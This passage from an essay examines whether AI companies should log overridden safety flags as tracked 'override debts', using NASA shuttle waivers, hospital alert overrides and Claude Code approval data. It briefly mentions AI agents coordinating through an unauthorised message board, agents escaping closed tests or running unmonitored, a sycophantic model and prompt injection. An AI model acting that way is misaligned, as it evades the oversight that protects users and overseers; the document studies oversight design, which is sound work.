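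A limit on renewals needs no technical knowledge either, but it is hard to find someone independent to enforce it. An airline that wants a second extension has to ask a regulator that can ground its aircraft, but no outside body has similar power over an AI company's internal tests. The nearest substitute is a board committee, which answers to the same company.

Graded approval needs some measure of risk. The military's main method relies on probabilities that AI developers mostly don't have, but its method for software only requires staff to judge how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. Even this method could fail if staff misjudge what a model can do, as OpenAI's staff probably would have on June 27.

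Compensating measures carry over well to AI when the problem is what a system can access, since engineers can remove access without understanding the model. They are less dependable when a model deceives its testers. A pilot who stays below a certain altitude knows which danger that avoids, but a company that has a person check a deceptive model's answers is relying on that person to catch what the testers may have missed.

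The lack of a measured failure rate matters most for the limit on total risk. A nuclear operator can add the risk from a broken pump to the risk from a faulty power supply because both are measured as a probability of core damage. An AI company has no common unit for the risks from a message board between agents and a chatbot that flatters its users.

It could still limit the number of open override debts. If a team could have no more than five, it would have to close one before a sixth override or stop the run. The limit would be arbitrary, and a trivial flag would count as much as a dangerous one. Teams would also be tempted to combine several flags into one entry, or to close debts by accepting the risk instead of fixing the fault, so accepted risks would have to count towards the five until the fault was fixed.

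## The case that records make overrides look acceptable

NASA's space shuttle programme kept much the same records that supporters of override debts want. It gave safety problems numbered entries, blocked the next launch while serious problems remained open, and required a named manager to sign before a launch could go ahead anyway. The programme still lost two shuttles and fourteen astronauts to faults that its engineers had been writing up for years.

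Critics of override debts can argue that, as at NASA, a register at an AI company would not stop people from getting used to overrides. Some would add that it would speed this up, because every entry leaves a signed reason that the next person can cite, much as people can come to treat a fine as a price they are content to pay. NASA's history is good evidence that a register may fail to stop this drift, but much weaker evidence that a register makes it worse.

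### Vaughan's account of Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because a joint in one of its booster rockets leaked hot gas. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed damage, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. On the night before the launch, Thiokol engineers argued against flying in freezing weather, and managers overruled them.

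The managers who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe. When Vaughan began the research for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she expected to find that they had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule, and the many waivers in NASA's files looked like evidence of this. She then learned that NASA's procedures provided for waivers and that the managers had followed those procedures. As Barkett and colleagues summarise her view, she rejected the idea that the managers were "amoral calculators", who break a safety rule whenever they have more to gain than to lose.

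Vaughan describes a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated many times. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, and managers officially acknowledged that the risk had grown. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, the flight became part of the evidence at the next review. An override register would produce documents at the same two points, when someone logs the flag and when someone accepts the risk.

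If Vaughan is right, a company cannot prevent drift just by catching people who break the rules, since drift may happen without anyone breaking them. But she studied one organisation after a disaster. She explains how people can drift while keeping careful records, but not how many organisations keep such records without drifting.

### The launch constraint

The 1986 report of the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, shows that NASA tracked at least two obligations concerning the O-rings.

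After a flight in February 1984 damaged O-rings in both boosters, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed, due May 30. Thiokol sent a plan of work in early May, but the final response came on August 19, 1985, nearly fifteen months late. NASA had flown eight missions in the meantime.

The other was stricter. In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. This joint connects the exhaust nozzle to the rest of the booster. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches to erosion, while engineers had predicted at most 0.070. The backup ring had held, but it was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, responded with a launch constraint. Under a 1980 NASA memo, a constraint stayed in force until someone resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next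 flight. The constraint therefore created an obligation, and by default the shuttle was supposed to stay on the ground until someone met it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 10, 1985 | The constraint entered NASA's tracking system |
| July 29, 1985 to January 12, 1986 | NASA flew six missions, and Mulloy waived the constraint for each; engineers found heat effects or erosion on O-rings after five of them |
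| December 10, 1985 | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, while noting that a full solution would take some time |
| December 18, 1985 | Staff recorded Thiokol's closure in the tracking system |
| January 23, 1986 | Staff entered the problem as "considered closed" |
| January 28, 1986 | Challenger launched with no open constraint to waive |

The memo required a reason to think that the problem would not recur. According to documents read out at a Rogers Commission hearing, the entry for the first of the six flights cited a leak check and tests in which nozzle O-rings had survived erosion. The tests gave reason to think that a recurrence would be harmless, which is a lower standard. In practice, a rule for stopping launches had become a requirement to discuss the latest damage at the review before each flight. Mulloy testified that a constraint meant the project had to "address" the damage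 there. When Rogers asked whether that meant "think about it", Mulloy said no, it meant presenting data on whether the damage was within past experience.

Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who first wrote to request the closure, testified that a problem normally came off the list once someone had fixed it and verified the fix. His team was still working out how to fix this one. When Rogers asked why he wanted to close it then, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." As he understood it, the director of engineering at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wanted old entries cleared, especially those open for six months or more. Mulloy testified that he had refused the request and that staff had entered the closure by mistake, but because of the entry, nobody raised the constraint at the reviews for Challenger's last flight. An AI company that judged managers by their number of old override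 debts would create the same pressure to close them.

NASA's files also contain some evidence that recorded acceptances can encourage later ones. After a cold-weather flight in January 1985 damaged four joints, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis for the next mission, including a warning that low temperature made leaks past the first ring more likely. Managers cut the analysis to one page before the top-level review. That page described the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. It referred back to a review from the previous March instead of making a new argument.

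But acceptance began before anyone was tracking the problem. The first O-ring erosion in flight occurred in November 1981. It received no tracking number, nobody brought it up at the review for the next mission, and NASA kept flying. The constraint also applied only to the nozzle joint, while Challenger leaked at a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster. The field joint's entry listed "none" under launch constraints. Challenger is therefore poor evidence about what happens when an organisation places a binding constraint on the fault that later kills people.

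### Columbia's waivers and the foam deadline

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth. A piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA was tracking 5,396 individual hazards, and in 4,222 cases a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Of those, 3,233, or about 77 per cent, had waivers. A waiver let the shuttle fly with a potentially fatal weakness, and NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace the part. More than 36 per cent of the waivers, or over 1,160, had gone ten years without review.

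*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* cites a lower count from *Florida Today* of 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems, twice as many as at the time of Challenger. The newspaper may have counted a different set of waivers. On either count, the list had become a list of permanent permissions. An override register would become one too if nobody reviewed the accepted risks in it.

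The foam problem resembled an override debt more closely. The shuttle's designers had required that the tank shed no debris. During a launch on October 7, 2002, a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off and hit one of the boosters. NASA had classed every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an in-flight anomaly, and photo analysts recommended doing the same with this one. Managers instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a remedy by December 5.

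The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this date already allowed one mission to fly before the work was due, since the next launch was scheduled for November 10. Managers later postponed the date until after Columbia's planned launch and return. Columbia lifted off on January 16 with the work unfinished. Because the foam loss was classified only as an "action", the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's pre-flight review, and the review documents do not mention it.

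The debt had an owner, a task and a due date, but there was no consequence for missing the date, and the managers who wanted to fly could change it. They had a strong reason to do so because NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and risked losing political support if it was late. The investigators thought this schedule appeared to have influenced how managers treated the foam.

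NASA sometimes worked on a problem and then lowered the standard for closing it. After heavy tile damage in November 1997, engineers spent nine missions thinning the foam on one part of the tank and adding vent holes. Managers closed the anomaly once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level before the damage got worse, although the design still allowed no foam loss. A team that counts an override debt as repaid once an alert returns to its usual frequency would make the same mistake.

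The Board described this history as normalization of deviance, but that does not independently confirm Vaughan's account. Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume.

### Near misses and the studies of drift

Case histories cannot easily show whether near misses lead people to take more risks or whether organisations that take more risks have more near misses. Experiments can separate the two. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to operate a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on or wait when bad weather threatened to disable it. Participants who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed chose to drive more often than those who did not, although the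 stated chance of damage was the same for both groups. The effect appeared in students and in NASA staff and contractors. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that a near miss makes a situation feel less dangerous, even when people's estimate of the odds stays the same.

A reviewer who takes up an override debt two weeks after a harmless run is in a similar position, knowing that nothing happened and likely to feel safer than the evidence justifies. The experiments compared groups, which gives better evidence of cause than a case history does, but participants made simulated decisions with no real lives at stake. The experiments also did not test whether keeping a record helps or hurts.

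Later work suggests that a record's wording could matter. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like one that had been avoided. "Run completed without incident" encourages the second reading. An entry could instead explain what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. For the nozzle joint in 1985, the entry would have read "the first seal failed and a damaged backup held".

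Barkett and colleagues cite a 2023 systematic review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues, which found consistent evidence of this kind of drift across 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. It was a qualitative review of research that applied Vaughan's idea, so the researchers were mostly looking where they expected to find drift. The review is good evidence that the pattern is recognisable well beyond spaceflight. To find out whether registers make drift better or worse, someone would have to compare similar organisations with and without them, and follow the ones that never had an accident.

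### The same mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms described by Vaughan and later writers all operate in AI companies. The last column below describes what an override register could do about each.

| Mechanism | How it appears in AI development | What a register could do |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: schedules make safety work look like an obstacle | Competition leaves the people urging caution to prove their case | Little, unless a missed deadline actually stops the work |
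| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety | Collect the near misses, or supply precedents for the next one |
| Structural secrecy: division of labour keeps information from those who need it | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases | A good deal, if those people have to read it |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety tests | Nothing by itself |

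Structural secrecy can occur without anyone hiding anything. At OpenAI, knowledge of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. The Rogers Commission found that senior NASA officials apparently did not know that the O-ring constraint existed.

False assurance is easy to find in AI even where no one keeps a register of overrides. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. No reliable defence exists, yet companies increasingly let models act on untrusted text because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security. His examples suggest that false assurance can develop without records, so a company would not avoid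 it by keeping none.

Barkett and colleagues doubt extra accountability mechanisms because, as Vaughan points out, people drift while following the rules they have. Their own cases only partly support applying this doubt to registers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had got used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, "without systematic reporting or analysis", so better records might have helped. The Boeing 737 MAX is closer to what critics of registers fear. Boeing repeatedly expanded the power of a program that could push the aircraft's nose down, and each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

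They call for written answers to safety objections, but those answers would themselves be records, so the protection has to come mainly from the other half of their proposal, safety staff who can stop a release without the consent of managers who want to ship. They also propose that a company release a system in stages and move to the next stage only on positive evidence of safety. An uneventful first stage would not be enough. The person who wanted to expand the system would have to explain why it was safe, which would reverse the burden of proof that NASA had placed on its engineers by January 1986.

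They acknowledge that because they chose three thoroughly investigated disasters, their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also write that relaxed policies and departing safety researchers at AI companies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

One proposed way to tell learning from drift is to look at what happens before a company changes its policies. A company that is learning would change its rules after getting new safety information. If it is drifting, it would loosen its rules after competitive events, and clauses about what rivals do would become more entrenched. OpenAI's 2025 clause on relaxing safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model looks like drift by this test. Its rule that staff pause a run unless they can dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes looks like learning,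 since it came after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's narrowing of a security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, is harder to place. The timing suggests that the release schedule prompted the change, but the company also gave a safety argument.

Barkett and colleagues call the test only partial, and one difficulty is that a new model often brings competitive pressure and new safety information in the same week. The test might work better on a register than on published policies, because a register has many more dated decisions. An auditor could check whether managers mostly extended deadlines after new test results or just before launches. NASA's foam deadline would have done badly on this check, because managers moved it past Columbia's launch while the foam loss was still unexplained.

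### Whether independent authority would have helped

Supporters of override debts can reply that NASA's register failed because of how it was run. Mulloy, who had a launch schedule to meet, could both impose and waive the O-ring constraint. Staff closed the problem at the request of the company that had made the joint. NASA's rules required the booster project to report constraints to higher levels, but it did not. The Rogers Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centres answered to the organisations they were supposed to check, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

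The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came to a similar view and recommended that an independent technical authority own the safety requirements and all waivers from them. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board's main models were two US Navy programmes. SUBSAFE, which protects submarines against flooding, lets its managers adapt a requirement only if the organisation that sets the requirements and the one that verifies compliance both agree. The other programme runs the Navy's nuclear reactors, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

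The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones, but the two groups presumably differed in their rockets and budgets as well as in who checked them. And the Board picked all three organisations because they had done well, so these examples do not show how often independent authorities fail.

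Some of NASA's history counts against the reply. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of O-ring erosion and recommended that flights continue while engineers worked faster on a solution. The officials at headquarters did not report to Mulloy. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but the flights continued. Sending the record to people higher up did not help when they shared the managers' schedule and most of their beliefs.

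A separate safety office did no better in October 2002. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the headquarters safety office had estimated a 99 per cent chance that foam would not come off the same place again, although nobody had fixed the cause. The Board estimated that foam came off there on about one mission in ten. NASA's top safety official examined the reasons for flying, and officials at the meeting changed the label on foam loss from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". The new label was more accurate, but the shuttle flew with the same tank design.

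Supporters can fairly answer that this office was never independent. NASA created it after Challenger without the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had asked for, and much of the agency's safety work still depended on money from the programmes under review. Government auditors reported the funding problem in 1990, and it remained in 2003. Real independence might well have worked, but NASA did not grant it in seventeen years, despite a national disaster and repeated outside advice. An AI company would have to grant it to its own safety staff voluntarily, while competing with other companies.

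Even legal independence can weaken. The FAA can ground aircraft, yet it let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns. The people who decide on extensions therefore need their own source of information as well as a separate boss. The outside assessors now working inside some AI companies could supply that information, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that these assessors may refuse an extension.

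Another reason to doubt that a better-designed register would have been enough for NASA is that enforcing its deadline would have grounded the whole fleet. Suppose an independent authority had allowed the July 1985 flight and one extension. The third mission, in October, would then have had to wait for a repair. Some of the long-term solutions Thiokol was considering would have taken several years, and after the accident NASA needed 32 months to return the shuttle to flight. Any official who enforced the deadline would have faced great pressure to find an exception.

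An independent reviewer might have found a less disruptive safeguard. On all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, heat or gas had damaged field-joint seals. At 66°F or above, there were three such incidents in twenty flights. NASA and Thiokol already had these numbers, but managers compared only the flights with damage, which hid the effect of cold. A ban on cold-weather launches would have kept Challenger on the ground on January 28, when the joint was at about 31°F, while letting most other missions fly. This is much easier to see in hindsight. But a reviewer who had to approve each extension, and who wanted more evidence than the last safe landing, would have had more reason to plot all the flights than the people trying to launch the next one.

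A reviewer enforcing a deadline on an AI company's flagship product would face pressure much like that on officials deciding whether to ground the shuttle fleet. Unless the company had a fallback ready by then, the reviewer would probably sign one extension after another.

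## The case for tracking only serious overrides and forbidding some

A reviewer will struggle even more to enforce a deadline on a flagship product if the register holds thousands of others. A middle view would therefore treat only the few overrides that could lead to serious harm as debts, leave the rest without an owner or due date, and forbid anyone from overriding a handful of flags. Its supporters assume that most safety flags are false or minor, and that people who have to answer all of them soon stop reading any. The evidence on volume comes mostly from hospitals and from programmers who work with AI agents.

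### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn about an interaction with another drug, an allergy or too high a dose. The doctor can usually dismiss the warning by choosing a reason from a list. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug interaction warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many useless warnings that they stop paying attention to useful ones.

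Many of these overrides are good decisions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in most of which pharmacists or doctors had judged afterwards whether the overrides were appropriate. The results depended heavily on the type of warning:

| Type of warning | Overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
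|---|---|
| Allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Risk to older patients | 14.3–57% |

Only the allergy warnings clearly fit the middle view, since every study that judged overrides of them found that most were appropriate. For drug interaction warnings, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from none to nearly all, perhaps partly because each study set its own criteria. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm to patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. An AI company therefore can't assume that the flags its staff dismiss most often are harmless, and would have to check a sample of each type of flag.

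Removing trivial warnings in advance does not prevent frequent overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined clinics that had already screened out many unimportant drug interaction warnings, and clinicians still overrode 60 per cent of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers judged 68.2 per cent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, but the others involved some drug combinations that could harm the heart or cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so it may overstate how often clinicians in general overrode warnings inappropriately.

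Labelling a warning as severe does not guarantee attention either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which clinicians overrode 87.3 per cent of the most severe interaction warnings. More than half of the warnings concerned ondansetron combined with other drugs that affect heart rhythm, and clinicians overrode 96.5 per cent of those. People learn to ignore the top label when it is applied to a common situation that is usually tolerable.

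Clinicians often promise to follow up when they override a warning, and "will monitor" is among the most common reasons in both reviews. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure warning, 661 of 742 overrides came with a promise, such as to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These promises resemble override debts with no due date, though clinicians presumably keep some of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss an interaction warning and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test. Override rates therefore overstate how many warnings clinicians ignore.

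A doctor who dismisses a warning also tends to have more information about the patient than the software has. An engineer at an AI company may have no such advantage, because the alert may concern behaviour that nobody understands yet. The hospital figures are good evidence that when warnings are frequent, people override many of them, but they are little help in estimating what share of AI safety flags should be overridden.

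### Exceptions in patient-record systems

Hospitals also have something closer to an override register. Their record systems limit which patients' files each staff member may open, but staff can override the limit when care requires it. The system logs each override so that somebody can check it later.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined such logs from one hospital and found that the exceptions were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was huge and staff had often picked a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one.

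*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, reports Røstad's later count from eight hospitals over one month. Staff used the general exception 54,096 times, in 17 per cent of all look-ups, and a separate emergency-only route 67 times. Norway's code for health data requires hospitals to follow up every use of the emergency route as a deviation. At 15 minutes each, following up the emergency uses would take the eight hospitals about 17 hours in total, while reviewing the general exceptions would take more than 13,500 hours.

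This is close to what the middle view recommends, since it requires review of only a small class of cases. But even a manageable number of cases may go unreviewed. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four health trusts and found no systematic control or follow-up of staff access to records. At two of them, staff had borrowed one another's logins, so the logs may have listed the wrong names.

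An access rule protects privacy rather than warning that something is unsafe. Many of the exceptions also arose because the rules followed the hospital's departments, while patients moved between departments. An AI company would get a similar log if its monitoring tool flagged ordinary work.

### Approval requests from coding agents

Under its original default settings, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off altogether.

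Approving a request is different from overriding a warning, because requests appear whether or not anything looks wrong. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user might approve nearly all of them. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to rarer and larger questions, but a user may also reject a plan because it is not what they wanted.

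An experiment gives better evidence that attention declines. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and nothing marked the request as unusual. Failing to notice a danger also differs from dismissing a flag. Even so, the decline is what we would expect from alert fatigue.

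Users also auto-approve more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent.

This looks like override creep, but there are other explanations. The study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that the default settings require manual approval, so some users may just be adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Instead of approving every step by habit, they may be paying closer attention to the few that look wrong, as supporters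 of the middle view want reviewers to do.

### The cost of reviewing everything

If a company's tools raise 10,000 flags a week and its staff override 90 per cent of them, recording every override as a debt would add 9,000 entries a week to the register. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 2,250 hours, the weekly work of about 56 full-time reviewers. Tracking only the most serious 2 per cent would leave 180 entries and 45 hours of work, a little more than one person's week.

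These invented numbers understate the work the middle view requires, because someone first has to find the most serious 2 per cent of overrides. At 30 seconds per override, the sorting takes 75 hours, longer than the reviews. If alerts with the same cause shared one entry, a complete register could also shrink from 9,000 entries to 400, the number of distinct causes assumed in the table.

| Approach | Entries reviewed each week | Hours |
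|---|---|---|
| Review every override separately | 9,000 | 2,250 |
| Review one entry for each cause | 400 | 100 |
| Review the gravest 2%, if software can pick them out | 180 | 45 |
| Sort every override by hand, then review the gravest 2% | 180 | 120 |

Grouping alerts makes it practical to keep a complete register, but it can hide an important one. If OpenAI's staff had filed the June 27 alert under "network scans during hacking tests", they might have added one to a running count without mentioning the agents' message board.

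### Severity, reversibility and random sampling

A company that ranks flags by severity has to decide how many levels to use and what each one requires. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system that checks prescriptions and issues alerts at three levels. It intercepted 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2 per cent of those with a warning and about 1 per cent of those with a reminder. Fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts were mandatory. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

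The hospital had downgraded some categories, including drugs prescribed for an unsuitable condition, to reminders, and prescriptions in those categories were more likely to go through. According to the study, this is reasonable for low-risk categories. But a manager who wanted fewer override debts could do the same with a dangerous flag, for example by renaming "unauthorised communication between agents" as "unexpected file activity". NASA managers did something similar when they classed the foam loss before Columbia's last flight as an "action" instead of an anomaly. The company could make this harder by having someone outside the team set the level for each type of flag in advance, and by treating any later downgrade as an override that needs its own entry.

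Reversibility is often easier to judge than severity, because engineers usually know whether they have a backup. Anthropic now offers an automated check that approves or blocks Claude Code's requests in place of the user. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. In the experiment it stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, although Anthropic published that result to explain why it was making the check the default.

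A team can get around a reversibility rule by describing only the part of a decision that it can undo. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but it could not take back what the sycophantic version had told people. A team might also split an irreversible step into several that look harmless. Anthropic's check addresses one version of this problem by finding out whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, since the same command can be routine or leak data depending on where it sends the files. An override register should likewise rely on facts such as where data will go and how many people will use a system, and someone other than the person who wants to go ahead should decide whether the result is reversible.

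With random sampling, an override labelled minor can still be reviewed. Sampling is also a good way to measure how staff behave. If reviewers looked at 180 of the 9,000 overrides and found 54 careless, the true rate would probably be between 23 and 37 per cent. But sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. If nine of the 9,000 were dangerous, the chance that the sample would include even one is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹).

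Staff can still keep an override out of the sample by recording it as a false alarm or a duplicate, so reviewers should sample dismissed flags too. Even a sample can take a lot of work to check. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found that checking a few per cent of a large hospital's access exceptions would be a very large job.

The methods work better together. A company could review every one of the most serious overrides and a small random sample of the rest. The sample would also show whether staff were classifying serious cases as less serious.

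### Flags that nobody may override

In a trial published in 2010, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-absolute block on ordering warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with this antibiotic are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* that pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs. The researchers randomly divided 1,971 clinicians into two groups, and the computer refused such orders from one group.

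A clinician could get past the block by calling the pharmacy, or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times. They did not order the drug again within ten minutes after 57 per cent of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5 per cent of 148 cases in the group without the block. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, since a pharmacist's call could easily have come later. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed when the trial ended.

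The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial early because the block had disrupted treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board stopped the trial even though the researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without the block. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because nobody had reviewed what happened to the patients who received both drugs.

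An absolute block is easier to justify in AI testing, where a pause usually means delay and expense but doesn't leave a sick person without medicine. The Pennsylvania result is more relevant to live services. If a hospital relied on an AI system, a block that shut the system down could similarly delay care, so the hospital would need a fast exception for urgent cases or another way to do the work.

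The best candidates for a ban are overrides of flags that are rarely false and concern harm that could arrive before anyone could react (the containability test). A flag would qualify if it showed that an agent had reached the internet from a supposedly closed test or was about to run with its monitoring switched off.

Claude Code has a limited ban of this kind. Anthropic designed its automated check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. But the user can switch to another mode or run the command personally, so the ban restrains the agent much more than the person. An AI company that wanted to bind its own staff would have to close such routes or have someone outside the project control them.

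Staff also need to know what the ban covers. In many hospitals, nurses can override locked medicine cabinets to take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites work suggesting that confusion over which overrides are allowed may be one reason staff make so many. A short list with concrete conditions would be easier to follow than a rule against overriding "critical" flags.

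### Small overrides and a log without deadlines

People who want every override recorded reply that standards start to slip with overrides too minor to be tracked. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss true warnings. NASA did not assign a tracking number to the first in-flight O-ring erosion, and it had grown used to the damage by the time it imposed a launch constraint.

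Clinicians' reasons for overrides show a hint of the same thinking. One of the most common in Poly and colleagues' review is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. This can be good evidence for an individual patient. The same reason is much weaker for an AI system that has changed since its last uneventful run, but the reason looks just as routine on a form.

The evidence on habit also counts against a register of every override. Someone who dismisses 50 alerts without reading them will probably fill in 50 forms the same way. Hystad cites a study at an Oslo hospital in which a third of the staff who used the general exception most often did not consciously choose the reason they gave. Trials have tested whether having to justify an override changes decisions, but a reason picked by reflex does not help a later reviewer.

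A simple, automatic log would answer part of the objection. Software would record each flag, the time, the system version, what happened next and who made the decision, without requiring a form, an owner or a deadline. The company could then see whether one team was overriding more often each month, and draw random samples. If a flag that everyone considered minor turned out to matter, investigators could find every earlier case.

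Such a log would omit the reasoning and most of what people knew when they decided. For June 27, it would have shown that an alert fired and the run continued, but not that responders had found a message board, unless somebody attached their notes. Hospital access logs have the same weakness, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), which lists limited context among the gaps found in early research.

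Software can reduce how much people have to read. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) reports that the University of Michigan's health system collected over 4 million access records in one week. The paper proposes that software match each access to an ordinary explanation, such as the patient's appointment with the doctor, and leave only the unexplained ones for people to examine. Such explanations accounted for over 94 per cent of accesses in the study. If that share held for the whole week, up to 240,000 records would remain, which is still far too many to read.

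Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo hospitals that narrowed the search further. Software scored about 7.3 million look-ups by how unusual they were and gave 150 an especially high score. Managers followed up 29. This made the review manageable, but it doesn't show that the software found most of the misuse. A serious AI safety flag can also look ordinary, as a network scan did during a hacking test.

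Even an automatic log can affect what people do. In a Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7 per cent of respondents agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading patient information they should have read. Engineers who know the company logs their overrides might similarly stop some harmless runs, though this would usually do less damage than a doctor not reading a record.

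The company could connect the log to the register by opening a debt when staff override the same flag, say, 50 times in a month. The debt would concern the flag itself, and its owner would have to fix either the underlying fault or the alert. The small overrides would then get one proper review with a deadline, instead of 50 separate ones.

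## Whether having to answer for overrides reduces them

Supporters of override registers expect people to override less often, or with more thought, once they know that somebody will ask them why. There seems to be no trial of this with AI safety flags. The best evidence comes from doctors who had to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic that guidelines advised against.

### A trial with antibiotic prescriptions

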